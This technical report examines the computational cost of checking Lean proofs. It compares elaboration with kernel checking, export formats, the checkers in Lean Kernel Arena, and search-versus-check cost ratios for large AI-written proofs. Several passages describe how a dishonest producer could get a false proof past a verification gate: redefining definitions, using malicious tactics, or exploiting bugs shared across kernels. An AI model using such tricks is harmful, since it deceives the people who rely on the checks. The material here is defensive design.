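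Much of the type-class time goes into searches that fail. Stoll traced a large group of them to `convert`, a tactic that proves a goal from a similar statement by proving that the parts that differ are equal. One shortcut is to show that their type has at most one element, which would make them equal. Lean tries this repeatedly, but it rarely works. One step in a number theory file spent 400 milliseconds on a failed attempt to prove that there is at most one function from the real numbers to the real numbers. Stoll estimated that failed searches of this kind took 5% to 6% of the build, slightly more than the kernel's share.

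The imbalance was even greater for one lemma that Stoll profiled, about the derivative of a Bernoulli function. The lemma took about 307 milliseconds in total, including 255 for type-class inference and 8 for the kernel. Loading Mathlib, which took 1.5 seconds on Ullrich's machine, would take several times as long as the lemma itself. An AI prover that restarts Lean for every short proof therefore spends most of its checking time on the import.

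Some files also differ widely from the average. In March 2023, one Mathlib file took 32 seconds to build, and Lean spent 27 of them compiling a single definition. The discussion in Ullrich (2023), *mathlib4 speedcenter*, traced the problem to proofs inside the definition that split into many cases, which the compiler did not need to process. Replacing these proofs with calls to the `decide` tactic cut the time for the definition from over 30 seconds to less than one, though neither version was difficult for the kernel to check.

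No profile published after April 2024 seems to give the kernel's share. The shares may have shifted since then. In *radar*, Murrills (2026) reported in February that interpretation added up to about three hours across all of Mathlib's files, in a benchmark run that lasted about 13 minutes. That would be a far larger share of a recent build's processor time than the 11% that Stoll measured. But the three hours is a sum of wall-clock times for tasks that ran in parallel, and the benchmark's maintainer replied that it isn't measured in quite the same way as total processor time.

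### A full build against the kernel alone

Lean Kernel Arena offers a more recent way to estimate the kernel's share. Its largest test is an export of all of Mathlib, which the official kernel checked in 33.7 minutes in the November 2026 results. Ullrich said in a 2026 talk that Lean can build Mathlib's more than 9,000 files in 9 minutes 30 seconds at 2,300% processor use. That is an average of 23 busy threads, or about 3.6 processor-hours in total. These figures suggest that a build takes 6.5 times as much computation as the kernel's check.

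That ratio is too low because the arena calculates its minutes from instruction counts instead of timing the checkers. It divides the number of instructions a checker executes by a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, which makes results from different machines comparable. The 33.7 minutes therefore represent about 12.1 trillion instructions, which a modern server processor can execute in much less time.

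Counting instructions on both sides avoids the problem. Mathlib's own benchmark recorded 186.1 trillion instructions for a build in November 2025, and an older version of the benchmark recorded 172.7 trillion for the same code. Gerbscheid's figures imply about 178 trillion in February 2026. A build takes about 15 times as many instructions as the kernel's check. At the arena's fixed rate, the build would take more than eight hours.

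By this measure, the kernel does about 7% as much work as a build, somewhat more than in the 2023 and 2024 profiles. Part of the difference probably arises because the arena's figure includes reading the export file and checking the parts of Lean's core library that Mathlib uses, which an ordinary Mathlib build does not do. Mathlib also grew between the build measurements and the export. The factor of 15 is therefore approximate. Random variation adds little to the uncertainty, since two builds of identical code differed by about 400 billion instructions, or 0.2%, in *Highly nondeterministic instruction count in radar?* (Murrills, 2025).

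Elaboration is also more sensitive to small changes in the library. One edit mentioned in the same discussion looked harmless to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard but coincided with a rise of 13.8 trillion instructions in the build. Buzzard had not yet confirmed the measurement, but if it was right, the edit added more work than the kernel needs to check all of Mathlib.

### Should a gate accept source files or proof terms?

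A gate that receives source files has to repeat the elaboration. For proofs like those in Mathlib, this takes roughly 15 times as much computation as running the kernel alone. The gate also has to run untrusted code, because a Lean file can define new tactics, which are programs that Lean runs during elaboration. In the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, suggested testing checkers against submissions that try to change files on the checking machine. The gate therefore needs limits on time and memory, as well as a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the submitted code can do.

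If the gate receives an export file, the producer has already elaborated the proof, and the gate runs no submitted tactics. The kernel still needs limits on time and memory. This adds little work for the producer, which has to elaborate the proof during the search anyway. The producer also needs the error messages from elaboration, which identify the tactic that failed. Kim and Yun use these messages as a training signal. The gate doesn't need them, because it only checks whether the proof is valid.

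The drawback of an export file is its size, because it has a separate entry for every node of every expression and includes everything the theorem depends on. In Lean, the proof that *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1 for natural numbers takes one line, since both sides are definitionally equal, but its export file is 572 lines long. The export of Mathlib is 112.1 million lines long, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, and the official kernel needs 9.9 GB of memory to check it.

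| Exported library | File size | Official kernel, arena time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's opening definitions (`init-prelude`) | 3.6 MB | 0.38 seconds |
| Lean's basic library (`init`) | 332 MB | 66.9 seconds |
| Lean's standard library (`std`) | 557 MB | 1.85 minutes |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 2.3 GB | 9.43 minutes |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 minutes |

The source text is far smaller, though its size has to be estimated. Mathlib had just over 800,000 lines in May 2023, when volunteers had moved about two-thirds of it from the previous version of Lean. Assuming 50 characters per line, that is 40 MB. Even if the library is now four times as long, its source is about 160 MB, and the export file is nearly 40 times as large. Compression might narrow the gap considerably. Mathlib's compiled files, which hold the same kind of proof terms in binary form, took up 3.1 GB uncompressed and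 200 MB compressed, according to Ullrich's 2024 slides.

Compiled files are a poor format for untrusted submissions. Lean loads them quickly because it maps their contents directly into memory, but this means no separate decoding step can catch a malformed file. Breitner's arena instead uses exported text in a format that encodes strings safely.

An export file also contains its own definitions. A dishonest producer could redefine the real numbers so that a hard theorem becomes trivial, and the kernel would accept the proof because it is valid for those definitions. The gate therefore has to compare the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement relies on, with a trusted copy. It also has to check the axioms that the proof assumes. SafeVerify, a tool that Rute (2025) describes, compares statements and axioms and reruns the proof terms through the kernel. If the gate already has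 a checked copy of Mathlib, it could in principle compare the library part of the file with that copy and run the kernel only on the new part.

A third arrangement is to accept source files, elaborate them in a sandbox, and pass only the exported terms to a kernel outside it. This keeps submissions small and prevents a malicious tactic from getting a false proof past the kernel. The gate has to run both stages, but on Mathlib's figures the extra kernel check adds only about 7% to the elaboration time.

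## What does it cost to check a proof again with an independent program?

On Mathlib, the fastest independent checker uses about 3% as many instructions as Lean's official kernel. Running every checker that ships with Lean comes to roughly 30% of a build.

### Why one kernel may not be enough

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs that could let a malicious submission prove a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), that bug did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs, which uses `comparator`. Ramana Kumar discovered the other bug, which was more serious because it could defeat `comparator` too, according to Lean's notes (2026) on the fix. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, since fixed, and Kumar demonstrated that a single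 proof could exploit both.

This weakens the usual argument for a second checker, which is that two separately written programs would rarely fail on the same proof by accident. A dishonest producer who knows which checkers a gate runs can write one proof that exploits bugs in all of them. Each extra checker makes that harder, since the producer needs a bug in every one.

Extra checkers also help developers find bugs. According to Lean's slides of June 2026, a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

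So far, the danger comes from people who look for bugs on purpose. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the external checkers and other proof assistants as AI models became good at finding them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to.

### How the arena compares checkers

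Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February 2026 and has 36 now, counting variants and two versions of the official kernel. Some are written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Each checker runs on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs, and 30 corner cases where either accepting or rejecting is acceptable. Most of the tests are tiny, but the Mathlib test has a time limit of 68.7 minutes. A tutorial set of 141 tests covers the features of Lean's type system one at a time, and the checker nanoda finishes it in 79 milliseconds.

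Lean Kernel Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and only then by their time on Mathlib. This order matters when a checker is used to decide which proofs to accept. The checker rpylean checks Mathlib in 96 seconds, which would place it fifth on speed, but it accepts four invalid proofs, so it ranks near the bottom. Checkers may decline tests that use features they don't support, and declined tests, crashes and timeouts don't count as errors.

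A checker with a perfect score rejects every faulty proof in the collection, but it may still have bugs that nobody has found yet. In February, Breitner reported in the Lean Kernel Arena discussion thread that writing the tests had already uncovered problems in both of the complete external checkers of the time.

The arena's times are instruction counts converted at a fixed rate, so a checker gets no credit for spreading its work over several threads.

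### Why some checkers are faster

Of the 36 checkers, 25 accept the Mathlib export, and 19 of those need fewer instructions than the current official kernel. The table gives Lean Kernel Arena results for the fastest checker and the others most relevant to this section. None of these checkers accepts an invalid proof. The last column covers the 247 tests that have a right answer.

| Checker | Language | Arena time on Mathlib | Memory | Other problems in tests |
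|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB | None |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.6 minutes | 4.2 GB | Declines 9 |
| nanobruijn | Rust | 13.1 minutes | 6.8 GB | None |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB | Declines 2 |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB | Declines 9 |
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB | Rejects 7 valid proofs |

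The developer of nano-lean does not seem to have published an explanation of why it is so fast. In its 63 seconds, it runs about 380 billion instructions, or 64 for each byte of the export file, compared with about 2,000 per byte for the official kernel. With so few instructions per byte, reading the file is probably a noticeable part of the work.

Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, gave two reasons in the arena's discussion thread for its lead over the official kernel. Nanoda only checks exported proofs, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management. Bailey was less sure of the second reason, that nanoda's way of labelling variables helps it reuse earlier results.

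Variables matter because proof terms contain many functions, and a checker has to process their bodies. In `fun x => fun y => x`, for example, it has to track what `x` refers to. One method is to generate a new name for `x` and substitute it throughout the body. If the checker reaches the same function again, it generates a different name, and a result stored under the old name no longer matches. Nanoda instead numbers such variables by their depth, so the same expression at the same depth looks the same each time and the stored result still applies.

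Nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda, with all the changes written by Anthropic's model Claude. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, it avoids the substitution altogether because it identifies a variable by the number of functions between its use and the place that introduces it. Those numbers have to change when an expression moves inside another function. Nanobruijn stores a single offset beside a pointer to the expression instead of rewriting the expression, so the move takes the same small amount of work however large the expression is. Copies that differ only in their offset share memory, and nanobruijn can reuse results from one depth at another. On Mathlib, it needs 18% fewer instructions than nanoda but 15% more memory.

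Another fork, sonanoda, skips some comparisons. Suppose a checker has to compare two uses of the same function, and one of the function's arguments is a proof. If both uses are well-typed and the other arguments match, the two proofs must prove the same proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so sonanoda doesn't need to compare their types, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* explains.

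A checker that is fast on average can still be very slow on particular proofs. One example is lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's translation of the official Lean kernel from C++ into Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2023) reports that an early version took 36% longer than the official kernel on Lean's own code. On Mathlib, the official kernel finished in about 21 minutes, but another developer stopped lean4lean after eight hours and, on a later attempt, after nine. One theorem in algebraic topology took the official kernel 9.4 seconds and lean4lean at least five minutes. After Carneiro fixed several performance bugs, lean4lean took about twice as long as the official kernel on that theorem.

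Lean4lean also adds less protection than its separate code suggests. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the checker probably shares some bugs with the C++ kernel because it follows the kernel so closely. The same concern applies to forks of nanoda, so the arena's 36 entries are not 36 independent checkers.

### A checker with a proof of its own

Con-leche reduces the need to rely on different programs having different bugs. It is a Lean kernel written in Lean, with a formal proof that it is consistent. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this means every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type corresponds to a set and each term to a member of that set. A false proposition corresponds to the empty set, which has no member that could correspond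 to a proof, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The result covers both programming mistakes in the checker and possible flaws in the logic it implements. In 2023, Carneiro was more worried about mistakes in the program than about the logic, because a large program has many places where trivial errors can occur.

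The consistency proof did not make con-leche slow. In October 2026, de Moura reported that con-leche executed 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib and took about 100 seconds on eight threads. In the November arena results, it executed half as many as the official kernel. The proof is about the program as a whole, so no part of it has to run when con-leche checks a theorem.

Breitner's earlier checker, a modified nanoda, was supposed to justify each of its own steps in set theory while it ran. For instance, whenever it simplified an expression, it also had to prove that the old and new expressions denoted the same set. This required a lot of bookkeeping and extra type checks. Breitner calls these checks a "certification tax" because their only purpose was to make the justifications possible. The program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner abandoned it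 because it was too slow for practical use.

Con-leche's guarantee assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. It also relies on the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof and could in principle have accepted a faulty one because of a bug. The proof would have to exploit that bug, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. The arena also has a 669 MB test named after con-leche, apparently an export of its code and proof, which the official kernel checks in 3.6 minutes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* records that nanoda accepts it too. If the export does include the consistency proof, two separately written kernels have accepted that proof.

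The guarantee also covers only the proofs con-leche accepts, so con-leche may not accept every valid proof. It declines nine tests, including one 863 MB development.

The remaining risk is that a bug in Lean's compiler or large-number library could make the compiled con-leche behave differently from the checker in the proof. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug. Con-ron is also faster, executing 44% fewer instructions than con-leche on Mathlib.

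### The price of running several checkers

Since version 4.35, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which exports a development and rechecks it with `leanchecker`, the official kernel without the software that normally surrounds it. The whole process runs in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, whereas the ordinary version might continue and give a wrong answer.

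The arena's figures give a rough estimate of the computing time this takes for Mathlib. The four extra checkers together take about 83 arena minutes, and the official kernel takes 34. If the hardened version of the official kernel takes as long as the ordinary one, the total is about 150 minutes, or 4.5 times the official kernel alone. The last column below compares each choice with the build of about 178 trillion instructions described in the previous section. This comparison leaves out the work of writing the export file.

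| Checkers | Arena time on Mathlib | Instructions as a share of a build |
|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | 63 seconds | 0.2% |
| con-leche and con-ron | 27 minutes | 5% |
| Official kernel | 34 minutes | 7% |
| Official kernel, con-leche and con-ron | 60 minutes | 12% |
| Everything in paranoid mode | About 150 minutes | 30% |

Con-leche and con-ron together need fewer instructions than the official kernel alone, so when both support a proof, using the two of them gives a stronger check and takes less computation. Paranoid mode spends about half its time on the two versions of the official kernel and about a quarter on lean4lean, which is closely related to the official kernel. Running all six checkers at once would shorten the wait but require about 45 GB of memory.

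Keeping the checkers compatible with new proofs may be a bigger burden than the computation. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers all accepted it. But *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the copies of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because they did not support one of its type definitions. The bundled lean4lean couldn't read the older core library that the proof used. Newer or matching builds of con-leche and lean4lean accepted the proof.

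A gate therefore needs a rule for proofs that a checker declines. If the gate ignores the decline, a dishonest producer could use an unsupported feature to avoid the strongest check. If it rejects the proof, it will block some valid work until somebody updates the checker.

### Developments of tens of millions of lines

In October 2026 de Moura warned that the current approach to external checking does not scale to the largest Lean projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines. The Tau Ceti project has more than 3 million and is growing fast, and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million. The repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, has more than 50 million, and people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion.

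If export size, checking time and memory per line were the same as Mathlib's, a project of 50 million lines would have an export file of about 120 GB, and the official kernel would need 11 hours of arena time and 200 GB of memory to check it. The file could well be larger, since the Riemann proof has 17 million lines and an export of 61.6 GB, about 50% more per line than Mathlib.

Eleven hours is tolerable for checking a finished project once, but not for checking it after every change. Most ordinary computers also wouldn't have enough memory. Using many threads shortens the check. On the evening of the Riemann proof's release, con-leche had accepted the export after just over three minutes on 64 threads, while the single-threaded official kernel was still running.

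De Moura proposes binary export files and incremental checking, and the Lean FRO is working on both. The current text format is very repetitive, so the 61.6 GB Riemann export compresses to 7.7 GB, but a checker still has to process all of the uncompressed text. A binary format could make the file smaller and reduce the work of reading it.

Incremental checking would let an external checker save its results and check only what is new or has changed. For example, Sutherland's page provides a separate 351 MB file that states the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems without their proofs. Almost all of the file consists of definitions and theorems from existing libraries. With incremental checking, a gate would not have to recheck that material for every submission, but it would have to protect its record of accepted results from tampering.

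## How large is the gap when both costs are known for the same proof?

Writing the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem cost roughly 10,000 times as much as compiling it once. It seems to be the only large AI-written proof with published figures for both writing and checking, and the estimate depends on the price of a token. For competition proofs, the ratio ranges from about 2 to tens of millions. For the Riemann hypothesis, people timed the checks carefully, but there seems to be no public figure for the search.

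Three prices convert the figures into money. A TPU-hour costs $2.18, the rate implied by the AlphaProof costs that Tsoukalas and colleagues reported. The other two prices are round assumptions of 5 cents for an hour on one processor core or thread and $50 for a million output tokens from one of the strongest models. Doubling the price of a core-hour would halve every money ratio below.

### A competition proof

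For AlphaProof, the search figures come from the four budgets that Hubert and colleagues published. The checking time, which includes both elaboration and the kernel, is assumed to be between 1 and 60 seconds on one processor core. Loading Mathlib alone takes longer than a second, so a one-second check is realistic only if the library is already loaded. A minute allows for a long script with slow tactics.

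| Search budget per problem | Chip-time ratio, 60-second check | Chip-time ratio, 1-second check | Money ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 2 | 120 | 87 to 5,200 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 720 | 43,200 | 31,000 to 1.9 million |
| 50 TPU-days | 72,000 | 4.3 million | 3.1 million to 190 million |
| 500 TPU-days | 720,000 | 43 million | 31 million to 1.9 billion |

With the smallest budget and a slow check, the search takes twice as long as the check but costs 87 times as much, because at these prices a second on a TPU costs about 44 times as much as a second on a processor core.

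The lower ratios are also more common. About three-fifths of the IMO algebra problems that AlphaProof could solve took no more than two TPU-minutes each, so the ratios in the millions apply to the hard problems, which are a minority.

Counting failures raises the ratios. For IMO algebra at the smallest budget, the chip-time ratio rises from 2–120 to about 4.5–270. The effect is much larger at the largest budget. When the budget rose from 50 to 500 TPU-days, each additional algebra problem solved took between 14 million and 830 million times as much chip time as checking its proof.

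The ratios for the 2026 agents are in the same broad range. h1, using GPT-5.6 Sol, proved the 2026 IMO problems for about $8 each. A check of 1 to 60 seconds costs less than a tenth of a cent, so the ratio is between 9,600 and 576,000. For the Putnam problems, which h1 attempted with a cheap open model at $1.08 each, the ratio is between 1,300 and 78,000.

The ratio is larger for open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* implies a cost of $10,000 per solution, which makes the ratio 12 million even if the check takes a full minute. These proofs may well take longer to check than competition proofs, but a check would have to use 20 core-hours to bring the ratio down to 10,000.

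### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive integers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean version of the proof that a team of Claude agents wrote over 11 days in August. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so their search compute includes translating the proof into Lean but not finding it.

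Dozens of agents worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and helps agents decide what to prove next. Anthropic says the agents generated about six billion tokens using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At $50 per million tokens, that is $300,000.

The finished project has about 13 million lines, which works out to 460 output tokens per line. A line of code takes perhaps 10 to 20 tokens to write, so nearly all of the output went into something other than the final text. Part of it went into review. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had covered only by argument.

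The checking cost comes from an assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the run, which Anthropic quotes. A clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. That is at most 563 core-hours, or about $28, for elaboration and the kernel together:

$300,000 ÷ $28 ≈ 10,700

The project contains 29,511 theorems, not counting about 533,000 small lemmas inside the proof files. Writing an average theorem with its lemmas therefore took about 200,000 output tokens ($10), and compiling them took 69 core-seconds (a tenth of a cent).

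Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, also compiled the code. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. By Ullrich's figures, a Mathlib build takes about 3.6 processor-hours, and 20 times that is only 72. The difference between 72 and 563 probably means that many of the 96 cores were idle for much of the build, although Ullrich's machine may also have been faster. If other jobs could use the idle cores, the build would cost less than $4 and the ratio would rise to about 80,000.

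The $300,000 is less certain than the $28. It leaves out the input tokens and the processors that ran Lean during the search. It probably also leaves out the failed attempts before the team switched to Prove2Me, even though they supplied about 7% of the finished proof's non-boilerplate lines. Including all of this would raise the ratio. But $50 is what customers pay, and Anthropic presumably spends less to run its own model. If the real cost were a tenth of the list price, the ratio would fall to about 1,000.

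The proof also received more checking than a single build. During the run, Prove2Me compiled each proof separately and took the statements it depended on as given. This kept each check small but delayed a complete check until the end. The morning after the last theorem was proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 from source. The next day, they built everything as one project. They then ran the released proof through Lean's kernel with `comparator`, and through nanoda with small speed patches.

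Anthropic doesn't report how long the two kernel runs took. If each took the same share of the build as the official kernel's check does for Mathlib, about 7%, then each added at most 40 core-hours. The four checks together would then take about 1,200 core-hours and cost $60, and finding the proof would have cost about 5,000 times as much as checking it. For a gate that receives only the export file and runs one kernel, the same assumption gives a ratio of about 150,000.

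The difference is much smaller in wall-clock time. The search took 11 days and the build takes about six hours, a ratio of about 45. Human checking was slower than either. In 1993, reviewers had spent two months on Wiles's first version when a question from one of them exposed a critical gap.

Keeping the proof usable adds to both costs, because each upgrade of Lean and Mathlib requires more writing and another full build. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair.

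### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all of the function's zeros, apart from a known family, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof, found with Claude, has 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

According to Sutherland, con-leche accepted the 61.6 GB export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours. It accepted 1,468,418 declarations, averaging less than a hundredth of a second of thread time each, and needed about 50 GB of memory. Nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads, or about 37 thread-hours.

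This tenfold difference is surprising, since the two checkers execute nearly the same number of instructions on Mathlib. Nanoda's threads may have been idle much of the time. Con-leche's result is closer to what its speed on Mathlib would predict. De Moura reported that it checked Mathlib in 100 seconds on eight threads, or 0.22 thread-hours. The Riemann export is about ten times as large as Mathlib's and took con-leche 16 times as many thread-hours.

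The official kernel took far longer. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reported that it had still not finished checking the export on the morning of 22 November. If this was the run that Sutherland had listed as in progress on the evening of 20 November, it had been going for more than 30 hours, whereas scaling up Mathlib's arena time by file size predicts about six hours. The Lean and Mathlib communities had already stated on 21 November that the official kernel accepted the export, so someone else's run apparently finished sooner.

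The time needed to compile the source is less certain, because Sutherland's log records when the compilation finished but not when it started. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate compilation of all 175,187 modules at the University of Waterloo but does not give its duration either. Dozens of people had compiled the code by the day after its release, so compiling it probably took less than a day on the machines they used.

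The other two libraries allow a rough estimate for the Riemann proof. At Mathlib's rate of about 1.4 processor-hours per million lines, it would take about 25 processor-hours. At the Fermat build's rate of up to 42 core-hours per million lines, it would take up to about 700 core-hours. The Fermat project is probably the better guide because it is also a very large proof written by Claude, but its figure includes time when cores were idle.

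Accounts of the search differ on how long it took. Maier describes a note by Alpöge with a timeline from 6 October to 16 November 2026, just under six weeks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta* article that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The timeline may cover only the later part of the work. Neither account includes a token count, and elapsed time is a poor substitute because the search could have used one agent or thousands.

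The length of the proof gives a rough lower limit on the cost of finding it. At 10 tokens per line, writing out 17 million lines takes 170 million output tokens, which cost $8,500, not counting any reasoning or failed attempts. If the search used 460 tokens per line, as for Fermat, it produced about 7.8 billion tokens, which would cost $390,000. The table compares both amounts with the cost of each check.

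| Check | Cost of the check | Ratio if Claude only wrote out the code | Ratio at Fermat's tokens per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche on the export | $0.17 | 49,000 | 2.3 million |
| nanoda on the export | $1.85 | 4,600 | 210,000 |
| Full compilation, at 700 core-hours | $35 | 240 | 11,000 |

The real ratios are probably well above the lower set, and quite possibly above the higher set too, because the Fermat agents had a published proof to follow, whereas Alpöge and Claude had to find theirs. Maier also mentions a prose version, drafted with Claude, that ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish. At 500 tokens per page, that draft alone would add another 125 million tokens. The lower set still isn't a strict minimum, since scripts may have generated some of the lines, as they did for about a fifth of the Fermat project, and the published record doesn't set an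 upper limit.

A famous proof also gets checked many times. If 50 people each spent 700 core-hours compiling this one, the total would be about $1,750, less than half a percent of the estimated $390,000 search cost. The checking cost applies only to this version of the proof, because a rewritten version released five days later is far shorter.

### Proofs with only a checking cost

Lean Kernel Arena includes a 1.5 GB export named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The official kernel checks it in 11.2 minutes of arena time, and nano-lean takes about 16 seconds. The official check costs about one cent at the assumed price, so if writing the Lean proof cost even $100, it would have cost over 10,000 times as much as checking it.

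The search cost in such a ratio would have to be the cost of finding the Lean proof itself. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Dividing the cost of finding the written proof by the cost of checking the Lean proof would therefore compare two different proofs.

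Another Lean project proves the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros with imaginary parts up to 10⁸. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes its developers as reporting more than 6 million modules, 240 million lines and a build that took over 240,000 CPU hours on a supercomputer. At 5 cents per CPU hour, the build would cost about $12,000, more than 400 times as much as building the Fermat proof. If writing the code had cost $300,000, as for Fermat, it would have cost only about 25 times as much as the build.

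The proof of the full hypothesis covers every height, yet it probably takes several hundred times less computation to compile. A general argument can deal with infinitely many zeros at once, whereas a proof by calculation presumably has to work through them one stretch at a time, and every new check repeats that work.

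## Do long, heavily automated machine proofs take longer to check?

Longer proofs usually take longer to check, but length reliably predicts checking time only for whole libraries. In Lean Kernel Arena's tests, the official kernel takes 12 times as long to check one export file as it does to check another file four times its size. Heavy automation mostly adds to elaboration time, because Lean repeats a tactic's search every time it compiles the file.

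Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, observes that a sufficiently complicated proof can make a checker use vast amounts of memory, and that people have to repair proofs when the code they describe changes. Otherwise, in theory, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is correct.

### Lines, terms and steps

The length of a proof can mean the number of lines in its source, the size of the proof term that elaboration produces, or the number of steps the kernel takes to check that term. Here are two proofs of the same inequality:

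```lean
import Mathlib

theorem by_search (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]

theorem by_lemma (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  exact two_mul_le_add_sq a b
```

Each proof is one line long. The first uses `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities that involve products. It assumes the opposite of the goal, *a*² + *b*² < 2*ab*, and looks for a contradiction. The hint in brackets supplies the fact that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative. The tactic also multiplies facts in pairs, including each fact with itself, so ten facts can give 55 products. It then searches for multiples of the facts and products that add up to 0 < 0. Here the assumption and the hint are enough, because (*a* − *b*)² = *a*² − 2*ab* + *b*².

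The proof term leaves out the search but has to justify the algebra. It contains the steps that expand the square, reorder the terms and cancel them, each with the rule it uses and the structure on the real numbers that makes the rule apply. One line of source therefore becomes a large term. The term for the second theorem is just a library lemma applied to `a` and `b`. The kernel accepted that lemma when Mathlib was compiled, so now it only has to confirm that the lemma's statement matches the theorem.

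Other automated tactics also leave their failed attempts out of the proof term. `omega` solves problems in linear arithmetic over the integers, and `grind` combines several solvers and splits the goal into cases. A dead end makes elaboration take longer without adding to the term, though each case the proof needs does add to it.

The number of kernel steps can differ from the other two lengths, because a short term can require a long calculation and a large term may consist mostly of repeated expressions.

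### Storing what the search found

A proof writer can avoid repeating a search by storing its result. The command `simp?` runs Lean's simplifier and prints a replacement that lists the rules it used. For the earlier theorem that *x* + 0 = *x*, the replacement is `simp only [add_zero]`, which tries one rule instead of every library rule marked for simplification. `exact?` searches the library for a lemma that proves the goal and prints the line that applies it. `grind?` prints a version of the `grind` call restricted to the facts it needed.

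These stored forms speed up elaboration but often don't reduce the kernel's work, because `simp` and `simp only [add_zero]` produce essentially the same term. They save time for anyone compiling the source, but not for a gate that receives an export file.

Stored forms also break more easily. If a later version of the library renames `add_zero`, the stored command fails, whereas plain `simp` finds the rule under its new name. Mathlib offers a compromise called `says`, which keeps the search command and its stored result together. Lean normally runs the stored result and repeats the search only when a user requests it.

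### How AI-written proofs become long

Provers trained by reinforcement learning usually earn a reward for a correct proof, however long it is. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) reports that the resulting proofs contain redundant steps and use powerful automation where a simple step would do. For instance, Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the prose version.

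Fixing a proof from error messages tends to make it even longer. When Gu and colleagues gave failed proofs to Goedel-Prover-V2 for repair, most of the successful repairs were longer than the proofs the experiment started from. On miniF2F, the repairs averaged 644 Lean tokens (the symbols and names in the code), compared with 334 for the starting proofs. Agents that compile and patch proofs may well lengthen them too.

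Human-written proofs can also be very long. Langley cites the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, in which engineers wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. A fair comparison would need human and AI proofs of the same theorems, using the same library.

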